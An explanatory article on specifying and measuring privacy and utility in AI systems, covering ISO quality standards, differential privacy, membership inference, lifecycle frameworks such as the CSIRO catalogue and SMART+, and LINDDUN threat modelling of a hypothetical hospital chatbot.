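# Privacy and utility as quality attributes in responsible-AI engineering

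## Privacy and utility as properties an engineer can specify and measure

Responsible-AI engineering is the part of software engineering that tries to turn principles for artificial intelligence, such as privacy, fairness and safety, into properties a team can specify, design for and test. Governments, companies and research bodies have issued many such principles. Under Australia's voluntary principles, for example, AI systems should respect privacy rights and keep data secure, but a tester could not mark that requirement as passed or failed.

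Between February and April 2021, a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute how they handled responsible-AI principles in their projects. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, report that responsible-AI requirements were mostly either missing or stated as high-level aims that nobody could verify. Privacy was probably handled better than most. The topic of privacy and security came up in 17 of the 21 interviews, and one interviewee described a lengthy privacy impact assessment that led the team to build in privacy controls. But teams tended to assess risk only once during development, and such an assessment can become outdated if the system keeps learning from new data. The sample is small and most interviewees were researchers, so the study is better evidence that the gap exists than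 of its size across industry.

Utility is how well a system serves its intended task, and specifying it requires a measure suited to that task. For a translation tool, the measure might be the share of sentences a bilingual reader accepts, and for a census, the error in a town's population count. Privacy needs a specified measure just as much, but people also disagree about what they are measuring.

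### Quality attributes and scenarios

A quality attribute is a property of how well a system performs its functions. If the function is booking an appointment, for example, quality includes whether the system books it within two seconds and whether it avoids showing it to the wrong person. In *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, Pons and Ozkaya (2019) use the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a quality attribute as a property by which some stakeholder will judge a product's quality. They add that engineers should be able to quantify it on "some appropriate and practical scale of measure".

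A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so engineers cannot write down in advance everything it should do. Pons and Ozkaya argue that this limit applies to what the model infers, and that engineers can still know beforehand what quality they require. For example, a hospital can decide how often its chatbot's sentences may contain another patient's diagnosis, even though it cannot list every sentence the chatbot will produce.

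Software architects write down such a decision as a quality-attribute scenario. The scenario specifies a source (who or what acts on the system), a stimulus (what they do), the environment in which it happens, the response the system should give, and a response measure for judging whether the response was good enough. Many versions add the artefact, the component that the stimulus reaches. For example, a hospital might run a chatbot for discharged patients, built on a language model that can look up the logged-in user's record. The two scenarios below are for this chatbot and use invented numbers.

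| Part | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A logged-in patient | A patient sent home after surgery |
| Stimulus | Asks, openly or by a trick, for another patient's test results | Asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the medicines on the discharge list |
| Environment | Normal operation, with live access to the records system | Saturday night, with the same live access |
| Response | The chatbot refuses, does not reveal whether the other person is a patient, and logs the attempt | The chatbot answers from the patient's own record and the hospital's guidance, or hands over to the nurse on call |
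| Response measure | No disclosure in 10,000 scripted attempts | Over 500 test questions, two pharmacists judge at least 95% of the answers correct and none dangerous; at most 10% of questions go to the nurse |

Most of the work is in the last row. Without the limit on hand-overs, a chatbot that sent nearly every question to the nurse could meet the utility target. Without the utility scenario, the hospital could meet the privacy target by disconnecting the records system, and the chatbot would then be useless for the ibuprofen question. So the team has to run both tests on the same version. (The two measures can pull against each other, though they need not.)

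If all 10,000 independent attempts in the privacy test fail, the hospital can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 3 times in 10,000. It learns little about kinds of attack that the test script leaves out. The scenario also covers only one threat. Staff who read the chat logs, or a supplier who trains the next model on them, would each need a separate scenario.

### Where the international standards put the two

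Engineers who want a checklist of quality attributes usually turn to SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), a family of standards from ISO and the IEC. Its central list is ISO/IEC 25010. The 2023 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 16443 : 2024* (2024) reproduces without changes, has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Safety is new since the 2011 edition. Each characteristic has sub-characteristics. A team can compare its requirements with the list to see what it has forgotten.

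Privacy is not one of the nine characteristics. The nearest entry is confidentiality, a sub-characteristic of security, but it is a poor fit. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, describes security as protecting data so that people and other systems have the access that their authorisation allows. This description covers only access. If the hospital authorises its marketing department to read the chat logs, and the department uses them to advertise fertility treatment, most patients would call it a breach of privacy even though everyone who saw the data had permission to see it.

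The standards divide utility between functional suitability and quality in use. Functional suitability comprises completeness (the functions cover all the specified tasks), correctness (the results are accurate) and appropriateness (the functions help people get the task done, without unnecessary steps). Quality in use concerns the effects of using the product and has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019. arc42 lists its three characteristics as beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. According to the abstract of ISO/IEC (2023), a context of use must be specified before any of them can be applied. Pharmacists can grade the correctness of the chatbot's answers in an office before release, but whether patients understand those answers, and take fewer wrong pills as a result, depends on who the patients are and what state they are in when they ask.

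ISO/IEC 25059 adapts these lists to AI. Its first edition dates from June 2023, and the European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged the following year, as CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) records. Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the additions from the draft. Five are properties of the product:

- functional adaptability: the system can learn from data or from its earlier actions and use that in later predictions
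- user controllability: a user can step in, in good time
- transparency: the people concerned get appropriate information about the system
- robustness: performance holds up in any circumstances
- intervenability: an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm

The quality-in-use list also gained transparency and "societal and ethical risk mitigation". The committee changed the note on functional correctness too, which may matter more for utility than the new entries. According to the revised note, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Correctness therefore becomes a rate, and someone has to choose an acceptable one, as the hospital did with its 95%.

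A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 appears not to be in force yet. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) lists a ballot on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026 and a publication date of July 2027. In June 2026 ISO still listed the text as a draft whose voting had closed, although arc42 calls it a final draft, which would be a later stage. The draft follows the 2023 version of ISO/IEC 25010 and adds environmental sustainability and a quality model for AI services. Its product table still places confidentiality under security and has no entry for privacy. Privacy appears in a note on societal and ethical risk mitigation, as one item in a long list.

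The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on how to measure quality attributes. It is fairly concrete about correctness, recommending panels of experts where the system replaces expert judgement, comparison with existing systems, field trials, separate data for training, validation and testing, and continued checks on live data after release. It covers privacy under transparency, as a duty to understand, trace and document the processing that affects privacy. The specification deliberately sets no exact measurements or thresholds, because these vary with the system. ISO is preparing a replacement whose scope includes a set of quality measures. For now, even a team that follows the standards faithfully will have to devise its own measures and thresholds for the bottom row of its scenarios.

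### Is privacy a quality attribute at all?

Pons and Ozkaya list privacy separately, alongside security, data centricity, sustainability and explainability. They define it as people's ability to control and freely choose what others collect, use and disclose about them. A system designed for this should tell people what they are disclosing, explain what it infers from that information, and separate data collection from analysis, none of which good access control provides by itself.

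Their argument draws on regulated public services, with medical software as the example. They write that quality attributes in these services serve as the assurances a regulator needs to decide whether a system complies with the law. They add that the risk of individuals standing out in a data set has by itself discouraged many healthcare applications. If privacy can stop a project, architects should treat it as a design goal from the start. Lu and colleagues similarly view responsible-AI requirements as being like other quality requirements that cut across a whole system and open to the same kind of architectural analysis, though they found little of that analysis in practice.

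The standards committees have in effect decided otherwise, for decent reasons. Some parts of privacy are plain functions, such as a button that deletes a chat. Others lie outside the product. Two hospitals can run identical software on identical logs when only one has its patients' consent to study those logs, and inspecting the code will not reveal which one. Measurement is another difficulty, since Pons and Ozkaya want quality attributes to be quantifiable but propose no scale for privacy. They argue from examples in a position paper, which makes a case for attention to privacy but does not show that anyone can specify it.

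The measurement objection applies strongly to privacy as a single quantity but much less to its parts. A hospital can count disclosures per 10,000 attempts, or the number of days it keeps chat logs. It can also limit how much a published statistic or a trained model reveals about any one patient, and this limit has an exact definition.

### Differential privacy

Pons and Ozkaya point out that removing names from a data set often fails to protect the people in it, because someone with a second data set can match the remaining details and restore the names. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, a limit on the computation performed on the data that holds regardless of what else an attacker knows.

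Let M be a computation that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one unit of data, for example one patient's records. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality holds with the two data sets in either order. When δ = 0, which gives "pure" ε-differential privacy, adding, removing or changing one patient's data can therefore multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. Larger values of ε let each patient's data influence the output more, which weakens the protection.

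An old survey technique illustrates the definition. A hospital wants to know how many patients skip their medication. Each patient tosses a coin in secret. On heads, the patient answers truthfully; on tails, the patient tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who skips doses says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who does not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Any single "yes" may be due to the coin, but the hospital can still estimate the overall rate as 2y − 1/2, where y is the share of patients who say "yes".

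The coin flips make the estimate less precise. Suppose the hospital surveys 1,000 patients from a population in which 20% skip doses. The standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points if everyone answered honestly, and is about 3 with the coins. Privacy is measured by ε and utility by the standard error, which the hospital can reduce by surveying more people.

Suppose an attacker knows everything in the data set except whether Ann's record is in it, and initially considers both possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the output equal the original odds times the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without Ann's record. By the inequality, that ratio cannot exceed e^ε. Odds of e^ε to 1 correspond to a probability of e^ε/(1+e^ε), so even the best possible guess has at most that probability of being right.

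| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest guessing accuracy from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

For the coin survey, the formula gives 75%, which is how often an attacker who takes each answer at face value will be right. In most other uses, the figure is an upper limit, and real attackers do much worse, because the limit has to hold for the worst possible data and an attacker with nearly complete knowledge. At ε = 8, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing. A system with that setting may still resist every known attack, but the evidence for its privacy then comes from testing those attacks rather than from the theorem.

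How confident the attacker can become also depends on the starting odds. If the attacker gives Ann a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the data, an output can raise that to at most 0.73% at ε = 2 and 75% at ε = 8.

The second number, δ, is an allowance for failure. With it, the maximum accuracy of a guess that starts from even odds becomes (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is barely higher when δ is small. But this accuracy is an average, so it can hide rare, serious disclosures. A program that publishes each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise prints nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million patients and δ = 0.001, it would publish about a thousand records. Designers therefore keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

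People call ε and δ a privacy budget because each release from the same data uses up part of it. In the worst case, two releases at ε = 1 are equivalent to one at ε = 2. Later processing of an output cannot raise these figures unless it uses the original data again. The figures also mean little without the privacy unit, which is what the designers count as one unit of data. A limit on the influence of one chat message is a much weaker guarantee than the same limit on everything one patient ever wrote. Engineers can train models under such a limit with DP-SGD, which clips each example's influence and adds noise.

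Differential privacy limits the harm that can come to a person from taking part in a study. It is not meant to prevent harm that comes from the study's general findings. If a study finds that a drug causes liver damage, an insurer may draw conclusions about Ann because she takes the drug, and could do so even if she had never joined the study.

### What differential privacy leaves open

Most AI systems come with no such guarantee, so their developers need another way to find out what a model reveals. A membership inference attack tests whether an attacker can tell that a given record was in the training data. That fact is often sensitive in itself, as with a model trained on the patients of an HIV clinic. Models tend to fit their training examples better than other examples, so the simplest attack measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if the error is unusually low.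 Reza Shokri and colleagues, who brought the attack to machine-learning models in 2017, trained imitation models on data they controlled to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of these attacks, because an attack that is certain about one member in a hundred and guesses at random for everyone else scores barely above 50%, even though it exposes that one member. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues therefore argued in 2022 for reporting how many members an attack catches at a very low rate of false alarms. Although a successful attack proves a leak, a failed one doesn't rule it out, since the attacker may not have been good enough.

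Neither tool helps with the marketing department that reads chat logs with permission. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity (2004) is more useful there. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. An engineer describes a flow by naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells the chatbot about a pregnancy and the chatbot informs the midwife, the flow fits the norms of a hospital. If the chatbot tells the patient's employer the same thing, it violates the patient's privacy. A tester can measure this by collecting examples of flows, asking people to label them as acceptable or not, and counting how often the system gets them wrong. The result is only as good as the labels, and people from different places or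 professions will not always agree on them.

Another gap is that the chatbot's operator can normally read whatever the chatbot processes. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would prevent that, but in 2019 Pons and Ozkaya judged it too computationally demanding for AI systems. A secure enclave is a more practical compromise. It is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine, including its administrators, should not be able to read what is inside. The data is decrypted only there, and remote attestation lets users check cryptographically which software is running before they send anything. Users still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing timing or power use. Even if the hardware is flawless, an enclave doesn't stop a model that has memorised Ann's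 diagnosis from repeating it in an answer.

These measurements matter only if someone acts on them. A verification gate is a point at which work may proceed only if specified evidence meets a set threshold. For the chatbot, the hospital might refuse to release any version that misses either response measure in the table above. ISO/IEC TS 25058 partly defines such a gate, since it puts deployment after a final round of tests on fresh data but leaves the threshold to the organisation. A supplier that sets the threshold, runs the test and decides on the release can lower the threshold when the deadline gets close.

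Passing a gate also applies only to the version that was tested. Pons and Ozkaya write that, by 2019, the medical AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration mostly used "locked" algorithms, which return the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Test results for a locked system can stay valid for a long time, at least while the patients and their questions stay much the same. If a chatbot retrains each month on the previous month's conversations, the results of last month's 10,000 attempts apply to an earlier version.

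## Lifecycle frameworks: the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, SMART+ and the evidence behind them

The hospital in the previous section could write its two scenarios quickly, but it would still have to decide who runs the tests, when to run them, and what happens when the model changes or the chatbot shuts down. A lifecycle framework is a proposal for what a team should do about a quality attribute at each stage of a project, from requirements to retirement.

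A team that wants a verification gate needs to know what test result is good enough to proceed. The published frameworks offer much less guidance on this than on the activities for each stage, such as "test the model for leaks", which are fairly easy to name.

### The CSIRO pattern catalogue

The CSIRO researchers published a first set of patterns with their 2021 interview study. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem in a particular context. In a 2022 roadmap, the team divided the work into governance, development process and product design, then looked for patterns for all three.

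For *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) searched five academic databases and Google for material published up to 31 July 2022, and kept 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They excluded papers that dealt only with algorithm-level techniques, which they believed had already received a large share of the effort. Most research on differential privacy is of that kind, so the review largely leaves out the most exact measure of privacy. The review collects recommendations and examples of use, but a company's adoption of a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern works.

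The 24 governance patterns are for regulators, managers and team leaders, and range from certification schemes to ethics training. The 17 process patterns are for development teams, and each belongs to one stage: requirements, design, implementation, testing or operation. Product patterns are features to build into the system itself. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 of these and describes when they apply in a running system. For example, a sandbox applies while the system is serving users, and a "black box" recorder applies when the system is audited.

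The current web version of CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* maps its patterns to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also uses newer names, such as "RAI sandbox" instead of "ethical sandbox". The names below are the older ones.

### Privacy patterns and their drawbacks

Each full entry follows a template: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses.

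The *verifiable ethical requirement* is a process pattern for the requirements stage. It helps teams apply ethical principles that are abstract and not specific to any field. The team derives requirements that fit the system and gives each one acceptance criteria, so that a person or a machine can check it later. If nobody can find a way to check a requirement, the team should revise or remove it. Lu and colleagues note that some principles are hard to test quantitatively, and that when requirements conflict, developers usually follow one and override the other instead of looking for a balance.

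Removing requirements that nobody can check is risky for privacy, though sensible for most software. A hurried team might keep the count of disclosures, delete the harder-to-check requirement that information flow as patients expect, and then report that it meets all its privacy requirements.

The *federated learner* is a product pattern for cases where phones, cars and other devices generate huge amounts of data, but privacy concerns keep developers from collecting it. A central server sends the current model to each device. The device trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which the server combines into a new shared model. Ten hospitals could train a triage model this way without handing over any records. In the 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues list privacy and increased reliability as benefits, and sampling bias and a performance penalty as drawbacks.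 Sampling bias could arise, for instance, if the smaller hospitals drop out because their computers are too slow.

Keeping the records in place is a form of data minimisation, but it does not limit what the trained model reveals. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from the changes that a device sends back, or from the finished model. Secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined changes, helps protect what devices send back but not the finished model. To limit what the model reveals, the hospitals would have to add something like DP-SGD and choose a privacy budget.

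The *ethical black box* records critical data about a system's behaviour in a log that nobody can alter, so that investigators can later work out what went wrong. It improves accountability and traceability at the expense of privacy, the only drawback listed in the 2022 table. In the hospital, the log would permanently record what patients asked about their illnesses. If a patient wanted a conversation deleted, the log's design would prevent it.

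The *ethical sandbox* probably comes closest to providing a threshold. It runs the AI component in an emulated environment, isolated from the rest of the system, so developers can watch how it behaves before deploying it widely. Lu and colleagues recommend setting an "ethical margin", the highest probability of violating an ethical requirement that the team will tolerate, but they leave the number to the team. The hospital could take its margin from its privacy scenario, whose 10,000 attempts are enough to check a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

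These entries mention utility mostly when listing a pattern's drawbacks. The 2022 table lists performance penalties for the federated learner, the sandbox and duplicate components. Combining several models lowers training efficiency, and other patterns add development effort or operating cost. The entries don't quantify these drawbacks, so a team can't tell whether federated training would lower a triage model's accuracy by half a percentage point or by ten. "Performance" could also mean speed, which a hospital might give up far more readily than accuracy.

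There are exceptions. At the requirements stage, an *AI suitability assessment* has the team ask whether users would benefit from AI, since a few simple rules may be cheaper and more predictable. After release, a *continuous ethical validator* checks whether the system behaves appropriately and provides its intended benefits. Both patterns require the team to establish that the system is useful, but neither connects the result to a measurement of privacy.

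### The catalogue applied to a financial chatbot

CSIRO's list of the team's papers includes a 2023 study by Lu, Luo and colleagues on chatbots for financial services. They go through a chatbot's development stage by stage, identify the risks and recommend patterns to reduce them.

An imaginary bank could apply the published patterns to a chatbot. At the requirements stage, after a suitability assessment, it might leave balance enquiries to an ordinary menu and keep the chatbot for questions that customers phrase in their own words. It would then write acceptance criteria, such as no disclosure of another customer's transactions in a set number of attempts. During design, it could simulate customers who try to talk their way into someone else's account. During implementation, it would check the interfaces through which the chatbot reaches account data. Lu and colleagues suggest automating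 this check by comparing the interfaces with a structured map of the law. Before testing, the bank would review the test cases themselves, because including real customers' transactions could compromise privacy. It could then release the chatbot to a small group, keep the old version running alongside, and repeat the risk assessment as the model changes.

The bank has to supply every number in this sequence. It also has to think about who accepts the results. Lu and colleagues describe acceptance tests as a contract between the customer and the development team. If a supplier builds the chatbot, the customer is the bank, and the people whose transactions are at stake are not party to the contract. (A separate governance pattern, stakeholder engagement, could bring them in.)

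Going through the stages in this way can reveal a risk that no pattern in the catalogue addresses. But finding out whether the patterns make a chatbot disclose less would require comparing it with one that a similar team built without them.

### SMART+

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, propose a more compact framework, mainly for clinical research. One of their opening examples is a failure of utility. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals used to warn of sepsis, missed 67% of the patients who had it while raising alerts for 18% of admissions.

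SMART stands for safety, monitoring, accountability, reliability and transparency. The plus sign adds privacy and security, data governance, fairness and bias, and guardrails. Under each of these nine headings, Kandikatla and Radeljić list duties for six project phases. The main privacy and security duties are as follows.

| Phase | Privacy and security duties |
|---|---|
| Objective setting | Define data protection objectives and access policies; carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where one applies |
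| Requirements | Specify privacy by design, encryption standards, data minimisation and audit features |
| Design and development | Use anonymisation, differential privacy and federated learning; model the threats |
| Verification and validation | Test security and legal compliance; assess resistance to data leakage and to attacks that reconstruct training data |
| Deployment | Enforce authentication and role-based access; watch for intrusions |
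| Operation and maintenance | Monitor for breaches; keep incident response plans, retraining protocols and software patches up to date |

A team that works through this table is unlikely to forget privacy, and it will start earlier than the teams in the 2021 interviews that assessed risk only once. But the entries are activities, without criteria for judging whether a team has done them adequately. The design row includes differential privacy but no privacy budget or privacy unit, so a team could satisfy it at ε = 1 or ε = 50. The verification row includes resistance to leakage but doesn't specify which attacks to try or how often they may succeed.

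Kandikatla and Radeljić call for risk-tolerance thresholds under safety, limits on unacceptable bias under fairness, and alert thresholds under monitoring, although they leave the organisation to set all the values. They don't call for a threshold under privacy and security.

SMART+ covers utility more fully than the CSIRO catalogue does, mostly under reliability. The team sets targets for qualities such as accuracy and response time, tests them with confidence intervals and benchmark comparisons, and runs a pilot or a background trial before full release. However, these duties are listed separately from the privacy duties. If the noise from differential privacy pushes accuracy below its target, no step in SMART+ determines which requirement to relax. Later proposals, including SIED and LLM-CEG, try to test privacy and utility together before release.

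SMART+ outlines a verification gate in which reviewers check the validation results independently, an accountable person authorises the report, and only fully verified systems go into use. High-risk systems need every control at full strength, medium-risk systems need the essential ones, and low-risk systems need little more than a basic risk assessment. For privacy, though, the accountable person can confirm only that the team carried out the activities, because there is no stated result to check against.

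The framework's last phase is operation and maintenance, so it does not cover retirement, when the hospital would have to decide what to do with years of chat logs and a model trained on them. Kandikatla and Radeljić report no trial of the framework and leave practical checklists to future work.

### Policies as executable rules

A narrower approach turns the sentences in a privacy policy into rules that software can enforce. Suppose the hospital's policy is to use chat logs only for patients' care and for safety reviews of the chatbot. A developer can write a rule that allows a request to read a log only if its declared purpose is "care" or "safety review" and the patient has not withdrawn consent. The access system checks this rule at every request and records who asked, for what purpose and on what legal basis. The marketing department's request for logs to advertise fertility treatment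 would now fail.

Developers can also use the rule as a verification gate with a threshold of zero. Each time they change the software, an automated script can send a request with a forbidden purpose, and the new version goes no further if the request succeeds.

Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, review several such systems. In one smart-city design, software that manages residents' consent feeds an access-control system that logs the purpose and legal basis of each data flow. The access-control system is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Other researchers use language processing to extract rules from "user stories", the short descriptions of needs that many software teams work from. Developers were more willing to use such methods when the results were small and appeared in tools they already had, such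 as an issue tracker or an automated build. They made little use of heavier models without automation.

Two studies cited by Borovits and colleagues give good reason to check how software behaves instead of trusting its policy text. One found widespread mismatches between the code and the stated policies of mini-apps, small programs that run inside a larger app. The other looked at servers that offer encrypted look-up of web addresses, a privacy feature, and found invalid security certificates on roughly 60% of those using one protocol and 44% of those using another.

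Executable rules work best for yes-or-no questions about identifiable pieces of data. They depend on people declaring their purpose honestly. A marketing employee could falsely enter "safety review", although the log would at least make the lie discoverable. The rules can't easily detect whether a chatbot's newly generated sentence reveals a diagnosis. They also don't measure utility, so a system could pass all the tests by refusing every request.

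The three approaches compare as follows.

| | CSIRO catalogue | SMART+ | Executable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Requirements to operation | Objective setting to maintenance | Mainly design to operation |
| Meaning of privacy | One of several principles that patterns support | Data rights, legal compliance and security | Each use of data conforms to the policy |
| Meaning of utility | Mostly a cost among the drawbacks | Reliability targets such as accuracy | None |
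| Privacy thresholds | Acceptance criteria and an ethical margin, without values | None | Yes or no for each request |
| Who checks | The development team and its customer | Independent reviewers and an accountable signatory | Software, then auditors who read the log |

### What 90 studies of privacy engineering cover

To see how much research supports each stage, Borovits and colleagues searched four databases for studies from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to March 2025. They found 90 that dealt with privacy in a software-engineering setting and included either an evaluated system or working governance procedures.

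The reviewers labelled the findings in each study and merged the labels into 36 themes, each supported by at least two studies. They then grouped the themes into 13 dimensions, without fixing the categories in advance. To check the labelling, two reviewers coded a sample separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They reached 0.835 on the pilot sample and 0.842 in a later check, so the categories are at least reasonably reproducible.

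Each study received one primary dimension and, where the evidence justified it, some secondary ones. By counting which dimensions appeared together, the reviewers found two clusters and a link between them:

- **Mechanisms and evaluation:** privacy-enhancing technologies (such as differential privacy and secure enclaves), privacy metrics, and verification and testing. User-centred design and data minimisation with purpose limitation are more loosely attached.
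- **Governance and operations:** governance and accountability, transparency and communication, and organisational measures. Data subject rights, incident response, culture and training, and "lifelong management" (retention and deletion) are attached to these.
- **The link:** modelling and specification, which turns legal duties and threats into requirements that engineers can build and test.

The clusters may partly reflect how academics publish. A paper proposing a new privacy algorithm needs measurements to be accepted, whereas a paper about an ethics committee does not. The division still matters to a project, as the placement of the dimensions by stage shows.

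| Stage | Dimensions that dominate |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Modelling and specification; governance; organisational measures |
| Design | Modelling and specification; data minimisation |
| Implementation | Privacy-enhancing technologies; transparency |
| Verification | Verification and testing; privacy metrics |
| Deployment | Governance; organisational measures |
| Operation | Governance; organisational measures; data subject rights; incident response; transparency |
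| Retirement | Lifelong management; governance |

Measurement happens mostly during verification and approval happens during deployment, so someone has to pass the test result from verification to deployment. Borovits and colleagues describe this happening in secure research environments for health data. An approved researcher analyses records inside a closed system, and results leave it only after a check that they don't disclose anything about individuals. The check and the approval are part of the same release procedure.

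Other measurements are less ready for use. Studies of differential privacy usually report a trade-off curve of accuracy or error against the privacy budget. A curve is more informative than a single result, but readers must still choose a point on it. Some studies of privacy mechanisms reported accuracy but no measure of privacy. Tests of resistance to attack were common in machine learning but rarer in work on enclaves or blockchains, so it is hard for an architect to compare a model protected by noise with one protected by isolation.

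None of the 90 studies took the dimensions of data minimisation, incident response or lifelong management as its primary subject. The gap in data minimisation is partly due to how studies are classified. Training on the user's device minimises data, but a paper about it will often be classified primarily as a study of privacy-enhancing technology. Few studies start by asking how little data a system needs, except in settings such as phones and sensors, where local processing is already planned.

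The other two gaps look more serious. The review lists seven studies on retention and deletion, compared with 18 on differential privacy. Few of the seven tested deletion at scale or explained what to do when a patient demands erasure and a court has ordered the hospital to keep the record. On incident response, researchers describe reporting channels and tamper-proof logs but rarely run a full exercise from detection to notification. Both gaps would affect the hospital's ethical black box. One proposal in the literature is to delete a conversation's content and keep only a signed record of the deletion, which preserves accountability but loses some evidence.

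Borovits and colleagues searched only the academic literature, which they acknowledge may underrepresent what companies do. A firm may well rehearse its response to a data breach every year and publish nothing about it.

### Whether practitioners use such frameworks

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who build AI products. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average. Only two included controlled experiments, so the review is much better evidence of what practitioners think and report doing than of whether those practices make their products more private. Most participants worked in the United States or Europe.

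In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of the responsible-AI tools that researchers showed them. Since 2023, more participants have reported using checklists, software toolkits and model cards (short documents that describe a model's purpose and test results). More have also reported adapting general guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to their own procedures. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank responsible-AI concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Deng and colleagues attribute this to existing privacy law.

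Practitioners may rank privacy first without knowing how to protect it. A 2023 study in the review found that they often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy and federated learning. Both techniques appear in the design row of SMART+, but a team that cannot interpret ε will get little from being told to use them. Similarly, practitioners in another study ran every metric in a fairness toolkit without knowing which ones suited their model, and tried to justify the model with the metrics they picked.

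More than 100 of the 161 studies report that guidance is too abstract for everyday work. This criticism applies fairly directly to general frameworks, though dividing the work by stage partly answers it. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, organisations struggled with large technology companies' responsible-AI guidelines mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. The CSIRO catalogue and SMART+ provide those stages, but they don't adapt the content to a field or type of product, which practitioners also want. People who build chatbots say that standard toolkits are a poor fit for conversations. Little of this research so far covers generative AI.

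An even more common complaint, reported in over 120 studies, is that responsible-AI work came second to building and launching products. Teams had too few people and too little time, and start-ups struggled most. Some practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. A framework made of activities is particularly prone to this, because a team under pressure can do each activity quickly and badly and still complete the checklist.

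Companies sometimes find the resources when a regulator or a large customer insists, and reducing the work involved also helps. Deng and colleagues recommend putting responsible-AI checks into procedures that teams already follow, such as product reviews and launch approvals. This is consistent with the finding that developers preferred small privacy checks inside their existing tools. Deng and colleagues also found 19 studies that proposed tools for a particular use or stage, and the researchers had designed many of these tools with practitioners. In one study, AI developers and compliance specialists helped design an impact-assessment template, which users praised for matching the requirements of the EU AI Act while fitting into their normal development work.

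## Writing the requirements: threat analysis, PrivacyAkinator and the 2020 US census

The CSIRO catalogue and SMART+ tell a team to write privacy requirements, but the team has to work out what they are. The hospital's privacy scenario was a patient asking for someone else's results, which is the threat most people would think of first. Threat modelling is a more systematic way to find other threats. The team identifies what could go wrong in a system before building it, then writes a requirement to address each problem.

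### LINDDUN applied to the hospital chatbot

LINDDUN, which began at the Belgian university KU Leuven, is one of the most widely used threat-modelling methods for privacy. Its name is an acronym of seven types of threat: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance.

The analyst starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and organisations involved, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the flows between them. Suppose an outside supplier runs the chatbot's language model. The diagram then has eight flows. A patient types a question into the hospital's program. The program fetches the patient's record, sends the question and the record to the model, receives an answer, shows it to the patient and saves the conversation in a log. It passes some questions to the nurse on call, and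 safety reviewers read part of the log.

Next, the analyst considers whether each type of threat could arise at each point in the diagram. LINDDUN provides a threat tree for each type, with the general threat at the top and more specific causes below. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) notes that the method also comes with many concrete examples, because the categories are fairly abstract. For the chatbot, the analysis might produce the following.

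| Threat type | How it could arise | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Reviewers can join several "anonymous" conversations into one patient's history because they share a device number | Give each conversation a new random number |
| Identifying | A log without names still contains "I'm the head teacher at the village school" | Remove such details before review |
| Non-repudiation | A permanent log proves that a patient asked about an abortion | Delete the content after a fixed period |
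| Detecting | "I can't show you Mr Novak's results" confirms that Novak is a patient | Give the same reply whether or not the person is a patient |
| Data disclosure | The supplier receives the whole record when the question concerns one medicine | Send only the fields the question needs |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Patients don't know that reviewers read conversations and can't delete them | Show a notice before the first question and offer a delete button |
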